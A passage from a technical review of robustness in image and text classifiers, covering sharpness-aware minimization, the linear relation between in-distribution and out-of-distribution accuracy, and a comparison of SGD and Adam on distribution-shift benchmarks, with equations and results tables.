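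Relative sharpness in this form can also change while the network's predictions stay the same. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can make the measure arbitrarily large. Even the standard convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the measure on average compared with weights centred on zero. This matters for experiments that add the measure to the training loss as a penalty. Opazo shifted the weights of five trained residual networks so that the measure grew a hundredfold while the predictions stayed the same. After one training step with the penalty, the probabilities from the shifted and unshifted versions differed by 0.99 or more on some images. The shift was deliberately extreme, but the result shows that the effect of such a penalty depends partly on how the weights represent the function.

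### Training for flatness with SAM

Correlations across models can't separate sharpness from the learning rate, augmentation or confidence. A stronger test changes sharpness on purpose and then measures robustness. The usual tool is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020 to improve clean accuracy. SAM minimizes the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights,

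$$\min_w \max_{\|e\|\le\rho} L(w+e) .$$

Each step first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill along the mini-batch gradient, computes the gradient there, and applies that second gradient at the original weights:

$$\hat e = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w + \hat e) .$$

A step therefore needs two gradient computations, twice the cost of SGD.

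Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, SAM and adversarial training. Each run lasted 100 epochs, with an initial learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. The attack was ten-step PGD, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | $\ell_2$, 32/255 |
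|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 | 51.7 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | 95.6 | 45.1 | 9.4 | 56.3 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 | 64.4 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ 16/255 | 94.5 | 82.2 | 61.7 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 80.8 |

SAM with $\rho=0.4$ matched SGD's clean accuracy to within 0.1 points and was 16.5 points more accurate under the weakest $\ell_\infty$ attack. This is a good comparison because the clean accuracies match, but the attacks are much smaller than the usual CIFAR-10 limit of $8/255$. At $2/255$, SAM's accuracy is already down to 15.6 percent.

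Wei and colleagues recommend SAM as a less compute-intensive substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy must not drop. Their CIFAR-10 results weaken this advice. Adversarial training with a small perturbation limit, $16/255$ in $\ell_2$, reached 94.5 percent clean accuracy and far higher robust accuracy than SAM at every attack size. SAM's remaining advantage there is that it takes less compute, since ten-step adversarial training needs about eleven gradient computations per training step. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training with the same limit lowered clean accuracy from 76.9 to 74.8 percent, while SAM raised it to 78.7.

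*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same three researchers and others, added experiments with AutoAttack and Adam. The robustness figures below are for an $\ell_2$ limit of $32/255$.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
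| Adam | 93.9 | 13.9 | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

SAM's gain holds under the stronger attack, so it doesn't come only from weak gradients. The table also partly fills a gap in the seven-dataset study, which Ma, Pan and Farahmand ran without weight decay. In the table, with weight decay set to 0.0005, Adam was still 18 points less robust than SGD on CIFAR-10. But Zhang and colleagues used one learning rate for each optimizer, 0.1 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam, without tuning it.

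The size of SAM's gain depends on the network. With PreActResNet-18 and $\rho=0.1$, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 11.9 points over SGD. A wider residual network gained 2.4 points and a small vision transformer 2.9. On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, fine-tuning a language model with SAM instead of plain AdamW barely changed clean accuracy (84.6 percent with SAM, 84.4 with AdamW) but lowered the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7 to 17.1 percent. At least one of the paper's numbers is wrong, since accuracy under AutoAttack for SAM with $\rho=0.3$ on CIFAR-10 is 47.8 percent in one table and 57.8 in another.

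Both papers explain the gain with a simplified classification problem. One feature equals the label $\pm1$ with probability $p$, and no small perturbation can flip it. The other $n$ features are individually weak, with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is now a small constant and not a learning rate. An attacker can reverse them by shifting each a little. If the weak features each have weight 1, the most accurate weight for the robust feature is

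$$w^* = \frac{1}{2\eta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

Adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $\epsilon < \eta$ multiplies this weight by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$. SAM, which here perturbs only this weight by up to $\epsilon$, multiplies it by $1 + \tfrac23\epsilon^2$ according to both papers. However, their proof omits a factor of $1/2n$ in an exponent, and restoring it gives $1 + \epsilon^2/(3n)$.

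For $p=0.95$, $\eta=0.1$ and $n=100$, standard training gives a weight of 14.7. Adversarial training with $\epsilon=0.05$ doubles it to 29.4. SAM raises it only to 14.9, even when it perturbs the weight by up to 2. The theorem predicts the right direction, but the effect is far too small to account for the gains on CIFAR.

SAM may also improve robustness for reasons other than flatness. To first order, the loss it minimizes is $L(w) + \rho\|\nabla L(w)\|$, so it penalizes the weight gradient directly. By the first-layer inequality, smaller weight gradients tend to bring smaller input gradients, whatever the curvature. SAM could also change the network's confidence or the norm of its weights. The experiments show that SAM improves robustness to small attacks, but they don't identify the reason, because neither paper's main text reports the sharpness, weight norms or score gaps of the trained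 networks. Comparing several SAM and SGD networks with equal weight norms and score gaps would be more informative.

The gain also didn't carry over to corrupted images. On 1,000 medium-severity images from CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, accuracy was 34.91 percent for SGD, 29.60 for Adam and 32.60 for SAM with $\rho=0.3$. Adaptive SAM, which scales the weight changes by the size of each weight, reached 36.69. These figures look wrong, though. An adversarially trained network with 84.5 percent clean accuracy got only 15.67 percent, close to random guessing, which is hard to believe for medium-severity corruption. An error in preparing the images could explain this, in which case the ranking of the optimizers would mean little.

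## Accuracy on one distribution predicting accuracy on another

In the experiments so far, networks with nearly the same clean accuracy often differed widely in accuracy under attack or noise. Under natural distribution shift, such differences are usually small. When researchers test many models on newly gathered photographs, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on the new one so closely that little variation remains that the choice of optimizer could account for.

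### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The pattern emerged when researchers rebuilt well-known test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, wanted to know whether years of tuning on the same test images had inflated published scores. Besides ImageNet-V2, they built a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 in the same way. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and their accuracies lay close to a straight line. In percent, the fits were

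$$\text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{original} - 72.7 \;\;\text{(CIFAR-10)}, \qquad \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{original} - 20.2 \;\;\text{(ImageNet)}.$$

The linear fit predicts that a 110-layer residual network scoring 93.5 percent on the old CIFAR-10 images will score 85.3 percent on the new ones, and it scored 85.2. Both slopes exceed 1, so each point gained on the old images came with more than a point on the new ones. If tuning had inflated the scores, the most recent models should have gained less on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

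Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of photographs, filtering them by how often crowd workers selected each photograph as showing a given class. On the set with an average selection rate of 93 percent, models were 2.1 points more accurate than on the original images. At an average of 85 percent they were 3.2 points less accurate, and at 73 percent they were 11.8 points less accurate. On all three sets, the models' accuracies followed a straight line when plotted against their original accuracies, so the filtering moved the line but changed the models' ranking little.

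The line becomes straighter if both axes use the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy $a$ is $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Accuracies of 50, 84.1 and 97.7 percent have probits of 0, 1 and 2. The scale spreads out accuracies near 0 and 100 percent, where a percentage point is harder to gain.

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $q$. Each classifier has a skill $s$ and gets an image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Averaging over the images gives an accuracy with probit $(s-m)/\sqrt{1+q^2}$. For two test sets with difficulties $(m_1,q_1)$ and $(m_2,q_2)$, eliminating $s$ gives

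$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1+q_1^2}{1+q_2^2}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{1+q_2^2}} .$$

If the new images are harder but equally varied, the slope is 1 and the offset is negative. The calculation assumes one number describes each classifier, so an SGD network and an Adam network with the same ID accuracy would have the same OOD accuracy. Recht and colleagues presented this as an illustration and didn't claim it was the true explanation.

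### Effective robustness

If most models fall on a line, a fair measure of robustness has to subtract what the line already predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They fitted a line to the 78 models with ordinary training, using the logit scale, which is similar to the probit scale. Writing $\beta(x)$ for the OOD accuracy that the line predicts at ID accuracy $x$, they defined the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

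$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big).$$

For example, suppose the line has a slope of 1 and an offset of $-0.6$ on the probit scale. A model with 95 percent ID accuracy has a probit of 1.645, so the line predicts an OOD probit of 1.045, or 85.2 percent accuracy. If the model reaches 87 percent on the shifted data, its effective robustness is about 1.8 points. A model with 96 percent ID accuracy and the same OOD accuracy would have an effective robustness of about $-0.5$ points, since the line predicts 87.5 percent.

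On the same invented line, 94 percent ID accuracy predicts 83.0 percent OOD accuracy. An optimizer that raised ID accuracy from 94 to 95 percent would raise OOD accuracy by 2.2 points without making the network more robust in this sense. If a study reported only the OOD figures, this gain could easily be mistaken for robustness due to the optimizer.

Effective robustness can also mislead on its own. Suppose the model with 95 percent ID accuracy and 85.2 percent OOD accuracy answers half of all questions by picking one of ten classes at random. Its accuracy falls to 52.5 percent on ID data and 47.6 percent on OOD data. The line predicts only 29.6 percent OOD accuracy for a model with 52.5 percent ID accuracy, so this model has an effective robustness of 18 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a method changes a given model's OOD accuracy.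 Here it is about $-38$ points.

Adversarially trained networks show a milder version of this problem. Taori and colleagues tested models on groups of neighbouring video frames, scoring each group by its worst frame. On one of the two video datasets, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of $-8.5$ points, meaning that they were less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary ResNet-50s.

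Robustness to artificial changes is also a poor predictor of robustness to natural shift. Across the models that were not trained in the ordinary way, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and $-0.05$ with effective robustness to $\ell_p$ attacks. Ma, Pan and Farahmand measured an advantage for SGD over Adam under noise and attacks on seven datasets, but this is therefore weak evidence that SGD would help on new photographs.

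### Three thousand models on one set of axes

Recht and colleagues studied two rebuilt test sets, and Taori and colleagues limited their study to ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how far the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly on ID data alone, and measured each on an ID and an OOD test set. They plotted each model as a single point on probit axes, without averaging over random seeds. Including evaluations of partly trained networks, the plots use about 100,000 measurements.

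For CIFAR-10 the models included thirteen families of convolutional network, from VGG to EfficientNet, and older methods such as nearest neighbours, random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression on raw pixels. The table lists the shifts where Miller and colleagues found a linear trend. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD performance that this trend accounts for.

| ID data | OOD data | $R^2$ | Models |
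|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, photographs from ImageNet | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
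| YCB-Objects, rendered household objects | Other background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images | Later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, wildlife photographs | Other cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The pattern also holds on YCB-Objects, where the task was to estimate an object's position and orientation, so it isn't limited to classification. The wildlife scores are noisier partly because many species appear in ten or fewer test images.

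Miller and colleagues then trained residual networks with 18 to 101 layers on CIFAR-10, using learning rates from 0.00001 to 10, momentum from 0.33 to 0.99 and weight decay from 0.00001 to 100,000. They also evaluated networks after each of 350 epochs and trained others on subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 images. All of these models stayed on the line for CIFAR-10.2, with $R^2$ of 0.99 in each experiment. The same held for CINIC-10, for fog and for average accuracy on the satellite images. For accuracy in the worst-scoring region of the world, $R^2$ stayed above 0.91.

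On these shifts, a better learning rate or a longer run moves a model up the line without moving the line itself. A better optimizer would plausibly do the same, but Miller and colleagues didn't test this directly. They say that their models differed in optimization algorithm, among other things, but the sweeps they describe don't compare SGD with Adam or vary the batch size. They trained the satellite networks with Adam and the pose networks using SGD with momentum. Other researchers later trained about twenty thousand models to compare optimizers on shifted data.

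An $R^2$ of 0.995 is also compatible with small effects. If OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the probit scale, a typical model lies about 0.04 from the line, or one point of accuracy near 85 percent. CIFAR-10.2 has 2,000 test images, so the 95 percent confidence interval for a single model's accuracy there is about ±1.6 points. Learning rates of 10 or weight decay of 100,000 must also have produced some very poor networks, which widen the range of accuracies and raise $R^2$. The plots rule out an optimizer effect of ten points on these datasets, but an effect of one point could go unnoticed.

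### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues also derived a line from a model of the data. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ has $d$ features, normally distributed around $y\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. The quantity $y\,\theta^\top x$ is then normal with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|$, so

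$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|} .$$

The shift replaces the mean by $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation by $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|} .$$

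The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction, and is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. In their simulation, with $d = 100{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.032$, the last term is typically about 0.05, which changes accuracy by about one point when accuracy is near 85 percent. Without that term, the relationship is a line with slope 0.7 that passes through 50 percent accuracy on both axes, unlike the lines with an offset that Recht and colleagues modelled.

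The derivation requires that $\theta$ doesn't depend on $\Delta$. Any training rule that uses only ID data meets this condition, whether it is SGD, Adam or a random search, because the data contains no information about the direction of the shift. Under these assumptions, the optimizer can move the classifier along the line by changing how well $\theta$ lines up with $\mu$, but it can't move the classifier far off the line.

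An attacker violates the condition by choosing $\Delta$ after seeing $\theta$. Setting $\Delta = -\theta/\|\theta\|$ changes the last term from a small value to $-\beta/(\gamma\sigma)$, about $-16$ in the simulation. This is why results on attacks and on natural shift can differ greatly. On CIFAR-10, under attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, ordinary networks keep 0 to 10 percent accuracy, while an adversarially trained network with 91 percent clean accuracy can keep about 65 percent.

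The line can also break when the features have unequal variances. Let the covariance matrix be $\Sigma$ and let the shift add independent noise of variance $s^2$ to every feature. The probits become

$$\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}} \;\;\text{(ID)}, \qquad \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta + s^2\|\theta\|^2}} \;\;\text{(OOD)} .$$

Their ratio depends on $\|\theta\|^2/\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$, which varies between classifiers unless $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity. Two classifiers with 95 percent ID accuracy can therefore respond differently to the noise. Accuracy falls to 87.8 percent if $s^2\|\theta\|^2$ equals $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$, and to 79.5 percent if it is three times as large.

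The three-frequency regression has this structure. SignGD left a weight on a frequency that never varies in the data, which adds to $\|\theta\|^2$ but not to $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$. So in the Gaussian model the optimizer can matter, but only under shifts that put variance where the training data had little. The regression's 15 percent difference in squared norm would lower the 87.8 percent above to 86.9.

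In a simulation with 500 features, Miller and colleagues gave 490 of them a variance of 1/2 and ten a variance of 1/200. Large weights on the ten low-variance features improve in-distribution accuracy. According to their simulation settings, the added noise has variance 1/8, which multiplies the variance of the ten features by 26 and the variance of the others by 1.25. On the noisy data, logistic and ridge regression models with stronger $\ell_2$ regularization did best, and logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty did badly.

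If the shift multiplies the whole covariance matrix by a constant, the ratio of the two probits is the same for every classifier, so they are again linearly related. Miller and colleagues tested this on real networks by adding two kinds of Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. Noise with equal variance in every pixel gave an $R^2$ of 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images gave 0.93. This agrees with the frequency experiments of Ma and colleagues, where SGD and adaptive networks differed most under noise in bands that carry little of an image's energy.

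### Shifts without a line

Among the 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise gave one of the worst linear fits between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the corrupted ones. The fit was better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 for every corruption, and Miller and colleagues left the reason open.

"Accuracy on the Line" found that, among natural distribution shifts, the largest exception to the linear trend between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was Camelyon17-WILDS, where a model must detect tumours in tissue from a hospital that isn't in the training data. Models with about 95 percent ID accuracy ranged from 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on the new hospital's slides. The $R^2$ between ID and OOD accuracy was about 0.40. It was still 0.39 after averaging each model over ten training runs, so differences between random seeds can't account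 for the scatter.

Much of the cause seems to lie in the data. The 85,054 OOD test images come from only ten slides, and images from the same slide resemble each other. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10.2 with a test set of 10,000 altered copies of a few originals. The fit was poor with one or two originals per class and much better with 100 or more. Repeating images in the training set weakened the fit far less, with an $R^2$ of 0.89 even at two originals per class.

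Randomly altering the colours of training images, to imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue, considerably raised average OOD accuracy and increased $R^2$ to 0.77. Averaging over ten runs as well increased $R^2$ to 0.95, but the colour changes also gave every model high ID accuracy, so this $R^2$ was measured over a narrow range. Without the colour changes, stopping each run at its best ID validation accuracy and averaging over seeds gave an $R^2$ of 0.77.

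On the wildlife photographs, weight decay seemed to increase effective robustness. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further with nonzero weight decay tended to lie above the line for networks without it. This is the paper's clearest case of an ordinary hyperparameter having such an effect, but the models that did best on both test sets used no weight decay. Miller and colleagues trained these networks with Adam, where an L2 penalty shrinks weights unevenly, so the effect might not carry over to AdamW.

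The linear trend between ID and OOD scores can disappear because of how the ID test set was built, even if the models' robustness doesn't change. An earlier version of the same wildlife dataset assigned photographs to the training and ID test sets at random. Cameras take pictures in bursts, so near-copies of training images ended up in the ID test set. The pretrained models then all had high ID scores but widely spread OOD scores.

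The relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-A bends at about the accuracy of a ResNet-50, because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than chance on ImageNet-A, and that above that accuracy each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

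Models that differ only in random seed can also perform differently on shifted data, as the fine-tuned copies of BERT did. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues reported similar differences in medical imaging. Miller and colleagues accept the evidence for eye images but question it for skin images, where four tests gave p-values of 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03, uncorrected for multiple testing.

### Models above the line

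Training on larger or different data was the main way to gain effective robustness. Taori and colleagues found that, among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main outliers on their four rebuilt or re-collected test sets had all been trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. Extra data didn't always help. A network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of $-0.23$ points.

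The amount of training data doesn't seem to affect effective robustness. Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set by factors of 2 to 32, and in another experiment reduced the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125. Both changes affected accuracy but not effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

The Gaussian model suggests one explanation, that data from another source can carry information about $\Delta$. When Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from a distribution related to the shifted one, OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell. Results for real models were less uniform. Two CLIP models, trained on 400 million captioned images, lay clearly above the line on the ImageNet shifts and, without any training on CIFAR-10, slightly above it on CIFAR-10.2. Models pretrained on ImageNet also lay above the CIFAR-10 line when applied directly, but returned to it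 after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Concurrent work found the same loss of effective robustness from fine-tuning. On the satellite images, pretraining raised both accuracies, but the models stayed on the line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that networks learn from ImageNet to handle varied camera angles, which helps with wildlife cameras but not with pictures taken from directly overhead.

### Inverse and missing correlations

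Later studies found cases where ID accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data poorly or even inversely. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found inverse correlations on several real datasets, so the best models on shifted data weren't the best on ID data. They point out that choosing models by ID accuracy, which is common and often recommended, then discards the models that do best on shifted data, so a study that does this can't find the trade-off.

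Such a trade-off can occur only if the data contain a feature that helps on the training distribution and hurts elsewhere. In Waterbirds, a classifier that uses both the bird and the background can be more accurate than one that uses only the bird as long as birds appear against their usual backgrounds, and less accurate when they don't. Training choices determine how much each model relies on the background, and therefore where it falls on the trade-off. This may also be why the learning rate mattered for the misleading cues that Barsbey and colleagues tested but not for CIFAR-10.2, where no cue is known to change its relationship to the label.

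*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features, which carry no useful signal, can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. Misleading cues can have the same effect by crowding out more complex features. For linear classifiers, the paper proves a lower bound on OOD error that depends on the noise and the nuisance features. The covariance formula above suggests how this could happen. Weights on features that hardly vary in the ID data barely reduce ID accuracy, but they can greatly reduce OOD accuracy once the shift makes those features vary. If so, an optimizer or a penalty that keeps such weights small should limit the loss of OOD accuracy.

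*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tested provenance shift, where the mix of labels from each data source changes between training and use. The strength of the shift strongly predicted worst-group accuracy on shifted data, but worst-group accuracy on in-distribution data did not, so the data caused most of the variation. However, the models differed only in random seed, over five runs, and a trend that would appear across a wide range of accuracies may not show up among such similar models.

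*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 models that differ mainly in their training recipe. It measures OOD detection, the ability to recognize that an input comes from outside the training distribution, which is a separate task from classifying shifted images correctly. Detection improved with in-distribution accuracy up to 76.19 percent, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative ($-0.08$). Most models in the lower range were adversarially trained. Adversarial training lowers accuracy and narrows the gaps between output scores, so the positive correlation may be due more to adversarial training than to accuracy itself.

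## Twenty thousand models compared on distribution-shift benchmarks

Miller and colleagues left open whether SGD and Adam networks lie on the same line. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) compared the optimizers directly on ten benchmarks, using more than 20,000 trained models. They concluded that SGD and its momentum variants do better on shifted data than adaptive optimizers, even when ID accuracy is the same.

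### Benchmarks, optimizers and search

Seven of the ten benchmarks come from DomainBed, whose image datasets each contain several domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches of the same objects. Naganuma and colleagues held out one domain per dataset for the OOD test and trained on the rest. The Backgrounds Challenge consists of ImageNet objects pasted onto backgrounds cut from other images. The two text benchmarks come from WILDS. In Amazon-WILDS, models predict the star ratings of reviews by new users, and the metric is accuracy for the user at the tenth percentile. In CivilComments-WILDS, models classify online comments as toxic or not, and the metric is worst-group accuracy over the demographic groups that the comments mention.

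They used a four-layer convolutional network for the two MNIST datasets, a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) for the other image datasets, and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, for text. They compared five optimizers: plain SGD, SGD with ordinary momentum, SGD with Nesterov momentum (which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights), RMSProp and Adam. On the Backgrounds Challenge, they compared only SGD with ordinary momentum and Adam, because each model took 256 GPU hours.

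Most results use empirical risk minimization, which simply minimizes the average training loss. They also tried invariant risk minimization (IRM), which favours predictors that work equally well in every training domain. If $R^e$ is the loss in domain $e$ and $\Phi$ the network, IRM in its practical form minimizes

$$\sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_v R^e(v\,\Phi)\big|_{v=1}\big\|^2 \Big].$$

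The factor $v$ multiplies the network's output scores. The penalty is zero only if rescaling the scores would not lower the loss in any domain.

For each optimizer and dataset, a Bayesian search ran between 200 and 1,160 training runs, using earlier results to choose settings that would maximize ID validation accuracy. Learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01 for every optimizer, and weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01. For Adam, the search also covered both averaging constants, from 0 to 0.999, and the stability constant $\delta$, from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-3}$. The search excluded much larger values of $\delta$ because they would have let Adam imitate SGD with momentum, and the comparison was meant to test Adam as people use it.

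### Results by benchmark

The table compares momentum SGD with Adam in two ways. The first pair of columns gives the average OOD accuracy of the ten runs with the best ID validation accuracy. For the second pair, Naganuma and colleagues sorted all runs into ten-point bins of ID accuracy and averaged the OOD accuracy in the highest bin. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Shift in the test data | Momentum, best ten | Adam, best ten | Momentum, top bin | Adam, top bin |
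|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Another photograph collection | 98.15 | 96.76 | 96.81 | 94.49 |
| PACS | Paintings | 85.60 | 82.36 | 78.58 | 70.86 |
| PACS, vision transformer | Paintings | 90.28 | 90.05 | 87.07 | 85.17 |
| Office-Home | Artistic images | 62.65 | 60.09 | 60.38 | 57.74 |
| TerraIncognita | Wildlife camera in a new place | 44.67 | 41.82 | 42.22 | 40.76 |
| DomainNet | Clip art | 55.96 | 55.67 | 57.40 | 56.05 |
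| Backgrounds Challenge | Random backgrounds | 78.99 | 75.55 | 74.98 | 69.14 |
| Amazon-WILDS | New users | 54.13 | 52.44 | 52.20 | 51.32 |
| CivilComments-WILDS | Worst group | 50.09 | 33.13 | 44.79 | 23.55 |
| RotatedMNIST | New rotation angle | 93.09 | 95.76 | 87.84 | 94.43 |
| ColoredMNIST | Reversed colour cue | 10.04 | 10.08 | 12.86 | 16.12 |
| ColoredMNIST, ResNet-20 | Reversed colour cue | 11.00 | 10.09 | 19.62 | 21.70 |

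In the first comparison, SGD with momentum led by one to four points on most datasets. The 17-point gap on CivilComments is much larger than any other. Adam did better on RotatedMNIST in both comparisons, although the paper's text lists that dataset among those that favour SGD. Naganuma and colleagues report that non-adaptive optimizers did better on 11 of 12 tasks when models are chosen by in-distribution (ID) accuracy. That count uses the best of the three SGD variants on ColoredMNIST, where plain SGD scored 10.4 percent and every optimizer did far worse than guessing.

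DomainBed's ColoredMNIST has a binary label, and in the test domain the colour cue mostly contradicts it. Fifteen percent of the labels were also flipped at random, so a classifier using only the digit's shape would score 85 percent. The selected networks followed colour, so they scored about 10 percent. When Naganuma and colleagues instead picked each optimizer's best model by its accuracy on the test domain, RMSProp reached 89.30 percent, Adam 73.92 and the best SGD variant 40.56.

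RMSProp's accuracy is above the 85 percent that a network can reach using shape alone. A network that read the colour cue backwards could score about 90 percent, so RMSProp's result probably comes from a run that happened to do this and was selected using the test data. Naganuma and colleagues attribute Adam's advantage to memorization. Adam fitted the training set almost perfectly, including the flipped labels, and its OOD accuracy rose as it did so.

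SGD variants also led on 10 of the 12 tasks when models were chosen by test accuracy, but some of the leads were small. The lead was 0.14 points on VLCS and 0.25 on PACS.

### Three shapes of the ID–OOD relation

Naganuma and colleagues describe three relations between ID and OOD accuracy. With increasing returns, each further point of ID accuracy brings more OOD accuracy than the last. They found this pattern on the DomainBed datasets apart from DomainNet, and illustrate it with PACS. DomainNet showed linear returns, where OOD accuracy rises in proportion to ID accuracy. CivilComments showed diminishing returns, as further tuning hardly improved worst-group accuracy once ID accuracy was high, especially with Adam. ColoredMNIST fits none of these well, because its reversed color cue makes the relation negative.

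A straight line on probit axes curves upward when plotted in ordinary percentages. On the invented line used earlier to illustrate effective robustness, one more point of ID accuracy near 60 percent adds roughly one point of OOD accuracy, and near 95 percent it adds more than two. The PACS pattern could therefore be compatible with Miller and colleagues' result, but the levelling off on CivilComments departs from it. Naganuma and colleagues report that some of their relations stay curved on probit axes.

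Increasing returns also make comparisons within a bin less reliable. On that invented line, ID accuracies of 92 and 97 percent, both in the same ten-point bin, correspond to OOD accuracies of 79 and 90 percent. If Adam's runs clustered lower in the top bin, the bin average would show a gap even if both optimizers lay on the same line. On PACS the gap was 7.7 points in the top bin and 3.2 among the ten best runs, as one would expect if this happened. In a separate PACS comparison where ID accuracy was nearly identical (96.79 and 96.78 percent), SGD with momentum led by 3.1 points in OOD accuracy.

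### Where the advantage holds up

Adam got at least as many runs as SGD with momentum on nine of the ten benchmarks, so a lack of runs doesn't explain why it lost. The search ranges are a bigger concern. Naganuma and colleagues say they drew learning rates uniformly between 0.00001 and 0.01 before the Bayesian search narrowed them. Only 0.4 percent of those draws fall below 0.00005, where people usually fine-tune BERT-type models with Adam. The search could still find that region, but many of its runs would fall elsewhere.

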